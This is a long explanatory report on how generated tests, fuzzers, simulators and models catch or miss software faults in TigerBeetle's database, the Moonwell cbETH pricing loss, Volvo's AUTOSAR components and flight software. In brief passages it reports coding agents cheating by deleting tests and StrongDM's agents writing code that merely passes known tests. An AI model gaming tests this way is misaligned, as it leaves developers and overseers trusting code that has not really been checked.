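The rewritten fuzzer creates random transfers, stores them in a detailed model and runs random queries against both TigerBeetle and the model. It checks the exact results instead of only their number, and it reproduces the missing transfers easily. Its inputs have less structure than the old fuzzer's, so it needed a better oracle. Kingsbury had already written one for his own tests, a 1,600-line model.

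A wrong assertion usually causes a false alarm, but an overly narrow generator produces only passing tests. The engineers concluded that a fuzzer that stops finding bugs may simply have exhausted the part of the program it can reach. They recommend running a simpler, broader fuzzer alongside each specialised one, even if it is less efficient. Coverage reports might also have helped here. Kingsbury writes that none of the four fuzzers ever ran the skipping part of the search, and a report would have shown those lines as unused.

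### More blind spots in 2026

The company kept finding gaps of this kind. *September in TigerLand* reports that the forest fuzzer had accepted a search that returned its results in the wrong order, or returned nothing. The generator was adequate, but the oracle was too weak to reject these results. More than a year after Jepsen's report, the fuzzer could therefore still have missed a bug much like the one Jepsen found.

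The next gap, a larger one, was in the fuzzer that tests the core of the database, which decides whether to accept each account and transfer. According to TigerBeetle's *October in TigerLand* (2026), this fuzzer had only ever sent batches with no accounts or transfers in them. The engineers rewrote it to generate realistic batches, and it soon found a request that could have crashed every replica.

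The request imported old transfers with their original timestamps. TigerBeetle also gives each batch a timestamp, and each transfer in the batch a slightly earlier one. Suppose the batch has timestamp 1,000 and TigerBeetle gives one of its transfers 997. An imported timestamp must be in the past. The validation code compared the imported timestamp with 1,000, but a later assertion compared it with 997. An imported timestamp of 998 therefore passed validation but failed the assertion, which stopped the program.

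Extra replicas don't protect against such a request, because every replica runs the same code on it and crashes in the same place. They do protect against failed disks and lost messages, which affect one computer at a time. Replicas share every bug, so they protect against bugs less well than Knight and Leveson's separately written programs.

Between August and October, an outside contributor, the GitHub user shioyama, prompted fixes for three other faults in the handling of imported transfers. The rewritten fuzzer has since detected one of them independently, so it could have found that fault before a user did. The engineers also began to record which of the database's possible responses their generated requests produce. A response that never appears suggests that the generator never creates the case that would trigger it.

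A simulator can also stop testing some of the conditions it was built to test. In September, after a change to how simulated time was handled, the engineers found that replicas kept running when the VOPR paused them. An assertion in the simulator caught this quickly. Without that assertion, the VOPR would have kept reporting passes even though it no longer tested pauses.

### Checks inside each replica

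Jepsen tests a database by checking its replies, but a cluster can reply correctly while one of its replicas is stuck. In August 2026, TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* described how the VOPR looks for such problems. "Protocol-aware" means the simulator can read each replica's internal state and is programmed with the rules that the replicas follow among themselves.

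In production, a replica compares its log with the primary's only when a periodic message arrives, because more frequent checks would slow the database down. In the simulator, whenever a replica commits a request, the VOPR compares it with the same request on all the other replicas. It also compares the structure of the replicas' indexes and the data on their disks.

The liveness checks also cover failures that a customer could not notice. Suppose three replicas each have three of nine blocks of data, with no block on more than one replica. Every block still exists, so the replicas should be able to exchange blocks until each has all nine. If a replica is still missing a block at the end of a run, the simulator searches the others and reports a failure if it finds an intact copy.

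The VOPR found a bug of this kind in September. A replica kept a queue of the blocks it was missing and regularly requested the first few from the other replicas. If those blocks never arrived, it never requested the rest, even when another replica had them. The replica now rotates the queue before each request. A test that checked only replies would probably have missed the bug, because the other replicas could still respond to customers' requests.

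However, these checks would not have caught the missing transfers. The replicas held identical data and ran identical code, so each would have left out the same transfers. Comparing replicas reveals only disagreements between them, so catching an error they all share requires an independent model like Kingsbury's.

### Simulators for AI-written applications

TigerBeetle's engineers designed the database for simulation from the beginning. Most companies did not design their software this way, so Antithesis sells them a substitute. It runs their programs inside a virtual computer that behaves identically every time. Its co-founder Will Wilson helped to develop this kind of testing while working on the database FoundationDB. SE Radio reports that he started Antithesis in 2018 after seeing how few organisations had anything like it. Jepsen, TigerBeetle and Antithesis have also run Kingsbury's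 tests inside Antithesis's virtual computer, in experiments he describes as early.

In October 2026, The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reported that corporate officers see rising demand for software that stress-tests AI-written applications. These tests simulate network problems and other disasters that people may not think to test for, including attacks by rogue AIs.

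In April, Antithesis (2026) announced tools that let coding agents run its simulations and correct their own code without human help. It argued that agents need an outside check because they try to cheat, for example by deleting tests. It also said that developers who use its product "know they can rely on the code AI generates". The trading firm Jane Street, one of its customers, led a $105 million investment in the company. *Verifying that AI-developed software actually works* (2026), Antithesis' advertisement for a product demonstration, says that language models write tests that are "far too simple (and often useless)".

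The argument for an outside check is sound, and StrongDM hides its scenarios for the same reason. But the promise that developers can rely on the result is too strong. A simulator finds a wrong answer only if somebody has supplied a suitable property and a generator that reaches the faulty case, and TigerBeetle's specialists sometimes got both wrong. The remark about useless tests serves Antithesis's interests, and the new bugs that Naziri and colleagues' agents found with tests they had written are some evidence against it. Keefer, who works for Antithesis, makes more cautious claims than its advertising does. He says his own experiments used tasks whose rules were easy to state, and that how to extend the method to messier software is an open question.

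There are no published results from running AI-written financial software in such a simulator. The nearest research is *PatchyBFT* (2026), which concerns replicated systems in general. It uses language models to rewrite parts of the code differently for each replica, to try to stop replicas from sharing bugs. The researchers ran four replicas with a mixture of 95 AI-written patches in a simulator with a fixed seed, and repeated this 100 times with different mixtures. They had already removed three faulty patches, but three runs still showed abnormal speeds. Because the seed was fixed, they could replay a failing run exactly while looking for the patch responsible.

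Banks are adopting AI coding tools without waiting for such results. PYMNTS's *Barclays Accelerates AI Rollout With Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that Barclays expects half of its developers to use Claude Code by the end of the year. Goldman Sachs is more careful and largely restricts such tools to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* (Yadav, 2026) warns that developers can now rewrite payment code faster than anyone can check its reliability.

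A small project shows how hard that checking can be. *I had Claude build a real fintech library in two weeks*, by the developer Jake Hoffman, describes software that turns records from the payment company Stripe into double-entry bookkeeping. He chose accounting because debits must equal credits, so a wrong entry has "nowhere to hide". That property is easy to test, but the test misses some errors. For example, an entry that books a customer's refund as an office expense still balances. Hoffman admits he isn't sure every entry is correct, and he has asked for somebody to audit them.

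## Finance: the Moonwell pricing error

On 15 February 2026 the lending platform Moonwell began to value a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Moonwell is made of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and move users' money automatically. Its developers had written the change that caused the error with help from Claude Opus 4.6. An accounting check like Hoffman's would have missed the error, because only the price was wrong and every loan and repayment still balanced. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, Moonwell held around $90 million.

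### A missing multiplication

Moonwell's users deposit one token as collateral and borrow others against it. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone can repay some of the debt and receive collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it. The contracts get each token's price from a feed, which the industry calls an "oracle" (unrelated to a test oracle).

The token was cbETH, which the exchange Coinbase issues against ether (ETH) that is earning rewards. The rewards accumulate, so one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. Converting that to dollars takes one multiplication:

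1.12 ETH per cbETH × $1,964 per ETH ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

At 18:01 UTC a proposal called MIP-X43 took effect. It moved Moonwell's main markets to new wrappers around their price feeds, so that Moonwell could collect some of the profit traders make from price updates. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted by Protos, the new cbETH feed "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". The feed returned 1.12, and the contracts treated this as a price in dollars.

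Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026), the most detailed account but an anonymous one, reports that bots started liquidating loans in the same block of transactions. If a user had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,500, a bot could repay about a dollar of the loan and take the cbETH, leaving a loan of about $1,499 with no collateral. The bots seized 1,096 cbETH, worth $2.44 million according to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026). At $1.12 each, that would have cost them about $1,230.

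Other users exploited the error by borrowing cbETH. If Moonwell lent up to 80% of the collateral's value, a user could have borrowed 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000, against $100 of collateral. Together the two groups left $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans not covered by collateral. According to Rekt's breakdown, 58% of it was owed in cbETH.

Within minutes, Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. That stopped new loans, but liquidations continued because the price was still wrong. Correcting it required a vote and a waiting period, which exists to protect users from malicious proposals. Together they took five days and, according to the post-mortem, "could not be bypassed". A later proposal restored the old price configuration, as The Bitcoin Street Journal's *CbETH core market on Base expands supply cap to 4,000* (2026) reports.

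The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports that 181 borrowers had combined net losses of $2.68 million. The plan offered them about $310,000 at once and the rest from Moonwell's fees over the following year.

### What Claude is known to have done

A Moonwell developer submitted the changes containing the error, with a commit message that named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. That credit shows that the model helped, but not which lines it wrote. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as fixing the validation of a number, handling a case in which two configurations share a feed, removing an unused import, and improving a test to reject negative prices. The list does not include choosing the cbETH feed, so Rekt's evidence does not establish its conclusion that "the AI made the error".

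The change passed a human review, although nobody outside Moonwell knows how closely the reviewers read it. GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, also reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Moonwell's token holders then approved the proposal with 99.1% of the vote. There were also tests, and Claude had written at least part of one.

The security auditor Krum Pashov drew attention to the co-author line and at first blamed Claude for the fault. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he later softened this, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, but still criticized Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough. The machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), classifies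 the loss as an AI incident but also states that a human developer could have introduced the flaw.

### The test that was missing

The test that Claude improved contains the line `assertTrue(answer > 0)`. This is a correct property, but both the wrong price of $1.12 and the right price of $2,200 satisfy it. A fuzzer looking for crashes would also have missed the error, because the faulty feed never crashes and always returns a valid positive number. Measuring coverage would not have helped either, because the code runs every line even when it reads the wrong price.

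Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy identified the gap as the lack of any test for "price sanity". MIP-X43 was supposed to change who profits from price updates and leave the prices themselves alone. That gives a property which applies to every token: the price after the upgrade must agree with the price before it. In outline, the test is:

```
def test_upgrade(markets, proposal):
    before = {m: price(m) for m in markets}
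    execute(proposal)
    for m in markets:
        assert abs(price(m) / before[m] - 1) <= 0.05
```

For cbETH, the test computes |1.12/2,200 − 1| ≈ 0.9995, a price change of 99.95%. The limit is 5%, so the test fails before voting starts.

It has to run on real prices. Tools such as Foundry let a developer execute a proposal on a private copy of the live blockchain, frozen at a chosen block, where nothing that happens affects real users. The arithmetic shows why the copy matters. If r is the cbETH/ETH ratio and e is the price of ETH in dollars, the right price is r × e and the faulty one is r. The relative error is therefore

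|r/(r × e) − 1| = |1/e − 1|

The ratio cancels out, so whether the test catches the fault depends only on the price of ETH. With ETH at $1,964, the fault is obvious. But developers often test with made-up price feeds, and a developer who set every price to 1 would have had e = 1 and an error of zero. The faulty code passes the 5% test whenever ETH costs between about $0.95 and $1.05.

A metamorphic test could catch the error without live data. Doubling the price of ETH should double the dollar price of cbETH, but with the faulty feed the cbETH price doesn't change. Whoever writes that test has to know that cbETH's price depends on ETH's and remember to account for it, which is what went wrong here. The before-and-after comparison doesn't require its author to know what cbETH is.

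A careless version of the price test can repeat the bug. *The Moonwell Oracle Exploit*, by the pseudonymous blogger ohmygod, proposes checking that Moonwell's price is within 5% of a market price. In the sample code, the market price comes from a single feed, and the multiplication by ETH/USD appears only in a comment. If a developer copied the sample and connected it to the cbETH/ETH feed, the test would compare 1.12 with 1.12 and pass. The code and the test would then share an error, which can also happen when one model writes both.

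### Who could have thought of it

Nobody needed much imagination, because Moonwell had already lost money to bad prices twice in the previous four months.

On 10 October 2025, during a market crash, Moonwell's feeds priced three tokens below their market price on exchanges. Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline* describes how an attacker borrowed these tokens at 85% to 88% of the value of the collateral, then sold them at the market price for more than the collateral had cost. With $100 of collateral, the attacker could borrow at most $88 of tokens at Moonwell's price. Those tokens would sell for more than $100 only if Moonwell's price was less than 88% of the market price, so the feeds must have been more than 12% too low.

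On 4 November another feed valued one wrsETH, a token that should track ETH, at about 1.65 million ETH. A week later, Behnke (2025) wrote in *Explained* that Moonwell lacked guardrails to identify unrealistic prices. He wrote it for Halborn, a security company that has also audited Moonwell's contracts. The property that would have stopped the February error had therefore been published three months earlier.

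Since at least November 2025, Moonwell's public code repository has contained a file instructing AI agents to act as a senior blockchain developer. Its checklists include fuzzing, invariant testing, fork testing (running tests on a copy of the live chain) and 100% test coverage. There is no evidence that anyone used the file for the faulty change. Even if someone had, an agent could have satisfied most of the checklists with assertions like `answer > 0`, because the file names kinds of test but gives no rule that a price must obey.

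An audit might not have caught the error. Halborn's *Contracts V2 Updates*, an earlier audit, covered some of Moonwell's price code but excluded "financial-related attacks" from its scope.

The fourth incident was of another kind. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, reports that in August an attacker spent about $7 million buying MAMO, a thinly traded token, to push up its price, then borrowed almost $9 million against it. Price checks would have caught some of the four failures but not others:

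| Incident | What was wrong | Cost | Before-and-after test of an upgrade | Live comparison with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Feeds more than 12% below the market | $1.7m bad debt | Misses it | Catches it |
| November 2025 | Absurd value from a working feed | $3.7m bad debt | Misses it | Catches it |
| February 2026 | Missing multiplication | $1.78m bad debt | Catches it | Catches it, once live |
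| August 2026 | Real market price, pushed up by the attacker | Almost $9m taken | Misses it | Probably misses it |

A test run before release can only check the prices available that day. In October and November, the code had not changed and the price data became wrong later, so only a check that kept running could have responded. Even a continuous check would not have been enough in August, because MAMO really was trading at the inflated price.

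### How tight the limit should be

The 5% limit is a guess, and it could miss harmful errors. In March 2026 another lender, Aave, priced the token wstETH about 2.85% too low, which a 5% test would not have caught. *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026) describes how this small error was enough to liquidate many borrowers, because they had borrowed nearly as much as their collateral allowed.

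A price check on a frozen copy of the chain needs little tolerance, because the market cannot move between the two readings and a working wrapper should return almost exactly the price it wraps. A limit of 1% or less would raise few false alarms. A live check needs more tolerance because prices on different exchanges always differ slightly. The lending platform Venus proposed a 10% threshold for its own monitoring in *2026 Week 18 VIPs* (2026).

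ohmygod suggests going further and having the contracts refuse any sudden large price change. That would have stopped the February liquidations at once. It could also block necessary ones in a real crash, when a lender most needs to sell collateral before it loses more value, so the guard would have to tell a broken feed from a bad day.

Safeguards are also code and need their own tests. The Aave error came from the mechanism meant to keep wstETH's price within limits. A proposal on Aave's forum, *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, reports that two of the mechanism's settings did not match and puts the total loss at just over 513 ETH.

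### Tests in place of review

There is a fairly strong case that this was an ordinary human fault. Moonwell's two earlier failures can be explained without AI, and ohmygod calls combining price feeds a well-known trap. Ohtamaa argues that an automated test suite catches such errors whether a person or a model wrote the code, and adds that Claude can write the tests. He also gave Claude the change and asked which price source was incorrect and why. By asking this, he told Claude that there was an error and roughly where it was, so a right answer would be weak evidence that Claude would have found it in an ordinary review.

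*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports a trial in which 26 AI agents looked for known vulnerabilities in smart contracts. In one lending project with four serious faults, only four agents found any. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best of these and found two, including a way to manipulate a price feed. In another project, it marked a feature with a serious bug as secure. Later models are stronger, but Moonwell's developers were using Opus 4.6.

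Others think that AI assistance made people less careful. Patrick Collins of the security company Cyfrin warned that AI is "really good at convincing you that your code is good". ohmygod argues more specifically that configuring a price feed by hand forces somebody to work out how the price is calculated, a step they can skip if they ask a model to do it. Protos adds that the developer's public profile showed more than 1,000 commits in a week, or one every ten minutes on average, day and night. Nobody could review work carefully at that rate, although the number of commits doesn't show how much code was in each. All of this is plausible, but none of it shows that Moonwell's reviewers would have caught the error in a change written by hand.

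The incident is evidence both for and against the claim that generated tests can replace review. Two kinds of review failed because the configuration shows only the name of a feed, which looks reasonable, while running it gives a price of $1.12. A test of a few lines would have caught this fault more reliably than any reader, which is roughly what Martin argued about checks in general. But Moonwell also had tests, partly written by the model, and they passed. It would have helped most for somebody to read the line `answer > 0` and ask which wrong prices it would accept.

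## Automotive: Volvo's generated tests for AUTOSAR components

A carmaker, unlike Moonwell's reviewers, who could read the faulty change, often cannot read the software in its own products, because a supplier may deliver a component in compiled form and keep the source code. In the early 2010s the Swedish company Quviq checked such components for Volvo Cars with generated tests. People wrote both the components and the tests. Many of the components carry messages between a car's computers, so a fault could endanger lives.

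### Parts that should fit together

A modern car contains 50 to 100 processors, according to Hughes in *Certifying your car with Erlang*. The AUTOSAR (AUTomotive Open System ARchitecture) standard specifies the basic services they all need, such as sending messages and storing data. Toyota, Ford and GM were among the carmakers that drew it up, according to Code Sync's speaker page for John Hughes. The standard is meant to let carmakers combine components from different suppliers, but Volvo found that these components often did not work together.

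AUTO-CAAS's *Automated Consequence Analysis for Automotive Standards*, a research plan that Quviq helped write, attributes part of the problem to suppliers competing on performance. They use whatever room for interpretation the standard leaves to make their own products faster.

Volvo therefore had a specification and a running program, and had to judge the program by its behaviour. Anyone who uses AI-written code without reading it is in much the same position. But when a test failed, Volvo could ask the supplier's engineers, who knew the code, whether the behaviour was deliberate.

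Arts reports in *Testing AUTOSAR components with QuickCheck* that an earlier attempt to write the tests by hand took more than 30 person-years of outsourced work, and calls the result a "disaster". Each developer wrote two to five tests a week, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 tests. AUTOSAR components have thousands of settings, and each small group of tests came with its own configuration. Suppliers often had to adjust a configuration before they could generate the code to test.

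### How a stateful model works

Unlike the infusion routine, a component that stores messages gives answers that depend on earlier calls, so a test of it has to be a sequence of calls. Mostowski, Arts and Hughes (2017), in *Modelling of Autosar Libraries for Large Scale Testing*, explain how Quviq's version of QuickCheck generates such sequences. Their example is an AUTOSAR circular buffer, which stores items in a fixed block of memory and returns them in the order they arrived. When it reaches the end of the block, it continues from the start. It has three functions: create, push (add an item) and pop (remove the oldest).

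The tester writes a model, a small program that keeps its own list of what the buffer should contain. For each function the model supplies:

- a precondition, which determines when a test may call the function (push needs an existing buffer with room in it)
- a generator for the function's inputs
- the change to the model's list (push adds an item at the end, pop removes the first)
- a postcondition, which the real result must satisfy (pop must return the first item on the list)
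- the calls that the function should make to other components, if any

QuickCheck puts together a random sequence of permitted calls, runs them on the real C code, and compares each result with the model's. Here is a short sequence for a buffer with two places:

| Call | Required result | Model's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| create, size 2 | a new buffer | empty |
| push 1 | success | 1 |
| push 2 | success | 1, 2 |
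| pop | 1 | 2 |
| push 3 | success | 2, 3 |
| pop | 2 | 3 |

Pushing 3 is the risky step, because the buffer has reached the end of its memory and must put the 3 where the 1 used to be. If it overwrote the 2 instead, the last pop would return 3 and the test would fail.

Let sᵢ be the model's state after call cᵢ. The property under test is

∀ c₁ … cₙ: (∀i: pre(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)) ⇒ (∀i: result(cᵢ) = expected(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ))

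In words, if every call in a sequence meets its precondition, every result must match the model's prediction.

The real buffer passed thousands of these tests, but the preconditions prevented any test from pushing onto a full buffer or popping from an empty one. The C function is supposed to return an error when a push fails. If it corrupted memory instead, these tests would not have detected it.

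The model also makes one call at a time, so it cannot expose faults that depend on timing. Hughes's *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane* describes an extension that runs two sequences of calls at once and accepts the results if making the calls one at a time, in some order, could have produced them. If two customers take a ticket at the same moment and both get number 1, the test fails, because customers served one after the other would get different numbers. The payment company Klarna had spent more than six weeks looking for a fault that damaged its database files every other month. With a model of under 100 lines, QuickCheck reproduced such failures in five or six calls.

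### A buffer that lies about its size

Mostowski and colleagues also tested a message box, a component that uses the buffer to hold the memory addresses of messages. To test the message box alone, QuickCheck replaces the buffer with a mock, which records every call and returns what the model specifies. When a test posts a message, it fails unless the message box calls the buffer's push function exactly once, with the same message. Mocks can also replace a car's hardware, so engineers can test on an ordinary computer.

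Testers can also make a mock faulty on purpose. The researchers changed one line so that the mocked buffer accepted any requested size but held only 128 items. The message box doesn't check for this, so the tests should have failed. They kept passing because the generator chose small boxes and short sequences, which never filled the 128 places.

The researchers then drew sizes uniformly from 1 to 256, made the sequences about 50 times longer, and gave posting five times the weight of fetching. With these weights, six calls add four messages to the box on average, so filling 128 places takes about 192 calls. QuickCheck found the fault in its 23rd test, with a sequence of 218 commands.

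To shrink a sequence, QuickCheck leaves out calls as well as reducing their inputs. After 1,056 steps, 130 commands remained:

```
create a message box with at least 129 places
post a message, 128 times      success each time
post one more message          failure, but the model requires success
```

No shorter sequence can trigger the fault, because the buffer would not overflow with one post fewer. Finding a failing sequence took seven seconds, and shrinking it took almost six minutes.

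The generator was the weak point, as it was with TigerBeetle's queries. The researchers knew what they had planted, so they could adjust the generator until it found the fault, which testers can't do with a real bug they don't yet know about.

### Two faults in suppliers' code

The best-documented fault was in a supplier's software for the CAN bus, a shared cable over which a car's computers exchange messages. Each message has an identifying number, and lower numbers have priority. Arts shows a sequence much like this:

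```
send 112              the bus accepts it
send 113 (extended)   the bus is busy, so the message waits
send 114 (standard)   the bus is busy, so the message waits
112 is confirmed      113 should go next, but the component sends 114
```

Identifiers are either standard, with 11 bits, or extended, with 29. The software stored both in 32 bits and set the top bit to mark an extended identifier, but did not remove that bit before comparing priorities. Extended message 113 therefore counted as 2³¹ + 113, or 2,147,483,761, and was given a lower priority than message 114. In a car, an urgent message could wait behind less urgent ones.

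A manual test of the queue and a separate test of the two formats would both have passed, because the fault appears only when a queue contains both formats. Hughes cites interactions like this as a reason to generate tests. A component with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, far too many to cover by hand.

The other fault Arts describes also needed an unlikely combination of events. While a message was waiting for the software to forward it to another network, the test stopped an unrelated group of messages, and the software never forwarded the waiting one. QuickCheck detected both faults by comparing the software's calls to other components with the expected calls.

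### What the 200 issues were

In *Testing AUTOSAR software with QuickCheck*, Arts, Hughes and colleagues (2015) report that they converted more than 3,000 pages of specification into models, tested many suppliers' versions, and raised more than 200 issues with Volvo and the suppliers. They describe their method as more efficient, more effective and more correct than the earlier manual one. They also had a commercial interest in it, since three of the four worked for Quviq, which sells QuickCheck, and the fourth, Hughes, had co-founded the company. AUTO-CAAS lists Volvo among Quviq's customers.

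Some issues are deliberate deviations rather than bugs. Quviq found both when it tested three suppliers' versions of an early set of components, and every supplier recognised some of the deviations as bugs. All three versions had already been tested. Kunze, Mostowski and colleagues write in *Generation of Failure Models through Automata Learning* (2016) that engineers often dismiss a failed test as a rare corner case. They tried to counter this by automatically working out in which other circumstances the same failure occurs.

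Many of the problems were in the AUTOSAR standard itself. In *QuickCheck at Work*, Hughes (2013) counts over 100 bugs in the standard and over 200 issues, but doesn't make clear whether the issues include the bugs. He also doesn't separate ambiguities from plain errors. Under one ambiguous rule, the software "shall optionally call" an error function "once" when a certain timer expires. Hughes asks whether "once" means once each time the car's computer starts, once per reset or once per expiry, and what "optionally" means for a test. When a supplier's software didn't match the model, Quviq's engineers reread the standard or asked Volvo.

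Mostowski and colleagues compared six of AUTOSAR's official CAN tests with their model, which rejected three. Those three did not account for one way transmission can recover, and AUTOSAR acknowledged the error.

Quviq had an unusual advantage in finding ambiguities because several suppliers had read the same document independently. When two suppliers chose different but defensible readings, their programs behaved differently. A team that has one AI model write both the program and its tests has no independent readings to compare.

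### The price of a model

The models for the buffer and message box are about as long as the C code they test, but the full AUTOSAR models are only about 20% to 25% as long as the C code, according to Mostowski and colleagues. Hughes (2014), in *Property-Based Testing with QuickCheck*, gives totals of 20,000 lines of models and 1,000,000 lines of C, so the models were 2% as long as the C. But the C code came from six suppliers, and the same models could test every supplier's code. If each supplier contributed about 167,000 lines, the models were about 12% as long as one supplier's code.

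The CAN model still took about 12 weeks, and engineers needed a course and some weeks of practice before they felt comfortable writing models. Hughes warns that many early failures come from errors in the model. Later, the same bug tends to turn up in every run, as it did for Lebar with ptxas. QuickCheck causes this by shrinking other failures down to that bug, so Quviq's engineers wrote each known bug into the model with a switch to turn it on or off. AI agents that write property tests might now do much of this work, but somebody would still have to decide what an ambiguous rule means.

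Some suppliers asked for the test suite in advance. Hughes answered that there was no test suite, because QuickCheck generates new tests each time. This makes it harder to write code that merely passes the tests, which StrongDM found its coding agents did.

### From passing tests to a safety case

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. A carmaker analyses what could go wrong with each function, derives safety requirements, and gives each requirement a level from A to D, with D for the most serious hazards. Higher levels require stricter development and testing. Suppliers usually write AUTOSAR's basic software before anyone knows which functions will use it, so the safety requirements are not yet available.

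AcSäPt's *Acceptanstest av säkerhetskritisk plattformsprogramvara* reports on a two-year project in which Volvo Cars, Quviq and three partners tried to solve this. They ran a safety-related use of the software on the model to see which AUTOSAR requirements it relied on. They then kept generating tests until the tests had visited every relevant state of the model, which they count as 100% coverage. The supplier does not have to hand over source code.

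The project's partners consider the usual coverage measures too weak for a safety argument. Even the strict measure MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself, can be met by tests that miss errors. The partners' own measure depends on the model being right and on stated assumptions, such as that the software treats most message contents alike. Without these assumptions, there would be far too many cases to test. A carmaker can ask the supplier whether the code does treat most message contents alike, but the supplier can't answer if nobody has read the code.

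The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 predates AI coding agents, so its general rules for software tools apply. The carmaker first asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one, and a code generator plainly could introduce one. The carmaker then rates its confidence that a later step would prevent or catch such an error. Unless that confidence is high, the carmaker has to qualify the tool, for example by validating it or showing that its makers followed a safety standard.

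A language model is a poor candidate for qualification because it may produce different code each time for the same request. It is easier to show that later checks would catch its mistakes. The safety argument then depends largely on the tests, so it is weak if the same model wrote both the code and the tests.

### Cruise control written by a model

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a language model write the code for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on their own computer, because carmakers want to keep their data private. People specified the required behaviour. No lives or money depended on the result.

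The generated C++ code had to pass four checks before it reached the simulator. Across three independent runs, the model needed an average of two attempts to get the program's structure right, two to make it compile, 4.3 to satisfy an automatic check of coding rules and eight to pass the unit tests, or 16.3 in all. When a unit test failed, Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details so that the model could not tailor its code to that test.

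The code then controlled the throttle and brakes of a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The lead vehicle behaved differently each time, again so that the model couldn't fit its code to one scenario. The requirements were:

- the gap to the lead vehicle had to be at least max(c_min, τ_min × v), where c_min is a fixed minimum distance, τ_min a minimum time gap and v the car's speed, as in the cruise control standard ISO 15622
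- the normal following distance was 10 m
- acceleration and braking had to stay below 5 m/s², except in emergency braking

All three programs kept a distance of about 10 m, mostly between 8 and 12 m, and never braked harder than 5 m/s², even in emergencies.

These properties allow dangerous behaviour. With a minimum time gap of one second, a distance of 10 m satisfies the first requirement only up to 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. At 100 km/h the gap would have to be 28 m. A car can also meet the braking limit and still crash. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs v²/(2 × 5), or about 77 m, to stop from 100 km/h. A vehicle in front that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 48 m. Even if the following car reacts at once, it needs a gap of 29 m but has only 10 m. Production cars usually have a separate emergency braking system for such cases, but a test of the braking limit alone would keep passing until the collision.

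The experiment was far from production conditions, with three programs, one function and simulated sensors, including a camera that supplied the distance to objects. Kirchner and Knoll did no road tests, which they write will be critical. A carmaker would also have to run the code on the car's own hardware, test it with failing sensors and in bad weather, and build the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. Current models are far stronger than the one they used and would probably need fewer attempts, but they would need better requirements just as much.

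### AI-written car software in 2026

Carmakers have published little about faults in AI-written code. Leggett (2026), in *Software gains cut Volvo Cars infotainment dev feature costs by 40%*, reports on work by Accenture and Google Cloud for Volvo Cars, which also hired Quviq. The article covers the cost of developing infotainment features, which are less critical to safety than brakes, and lower costs don't show that the code is reliable.

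*Generation and Verification* (2026) presents an AI assistant that generates, edits and verifies safety-critical car software. Its C code scored better than engineers' production code. The researchers warn against taking this result at face value because they found that the scores reflect what the automatic checkers reward, not a real advantage in quality. A team that relies on such scores to accept code without reading it could choose the worse program.

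*EmbC-Test* (2026) covers generated unit tests for C code at Hydac Software, which faces demands similar to those on carmakers. It warns that such tests can compile and run but still contain wrong expectations, and that "scaling tests is not the same as scaling confidence". Its system gives the model the company's requirements, existing tests and documentation as well as the code.

In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), researchers had language models write two car software modules and then tried to prove the results correct. For one module, the proof tools had verified the engineers' version but verified none of the generated ones. This does not prove that the generated code was wrong, because the tools had a time limit, but the researchers had chosen a limit that seemed long enough for correct code. Several of the generated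 versions had the intended interface, so they could have replaced the engineers' module without any obvious sign of trouble.

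## Aviation: generated code and the certification of flight software

Some airliners fly on code that no person has read line by line. Airbus, for example, has used a code generator called SCADE to turn engineers' diagrams into flight-control software. Regulators accept such code without that review only because the generator's makers have shown that it translates diagrams correctly. Nobody has shown anything similar for a language model, so an aircraft maker would have to check AI-written code as thoroughly as code written by a person.

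### What DO-178C requires

Regulators in the United States and Europe recognise the DO-178C document as a way to show that airborne software is fit for certification. It grades software by the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A (the loss of the aircraft) to Level E (no effect on safety). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, Level B 69 and Level D 26. At the higher levels, somebody other than the author has to do many of the checks.

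Engineers start with requirements for the whole system and break them down until each is detailed enough to program. They link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which exposes missing code and code that no requirement calls for. Reviewers compare the source code with the detailed requirements and with a coding standard. Testers write tests from the requirements, with an expected result for each, and run them on the compiled program. The tests include abnormal inputs, such as an impossible sensor reading.

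Testers measure coverage, or how much of the code those tests run. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and Level A adds the stricter modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If the tests miss some code, the team has to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, the code may serve no purpose, or it may be meant for a configuration this aircraft doesn't use.

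### MC/DC for "A and (B or C)"

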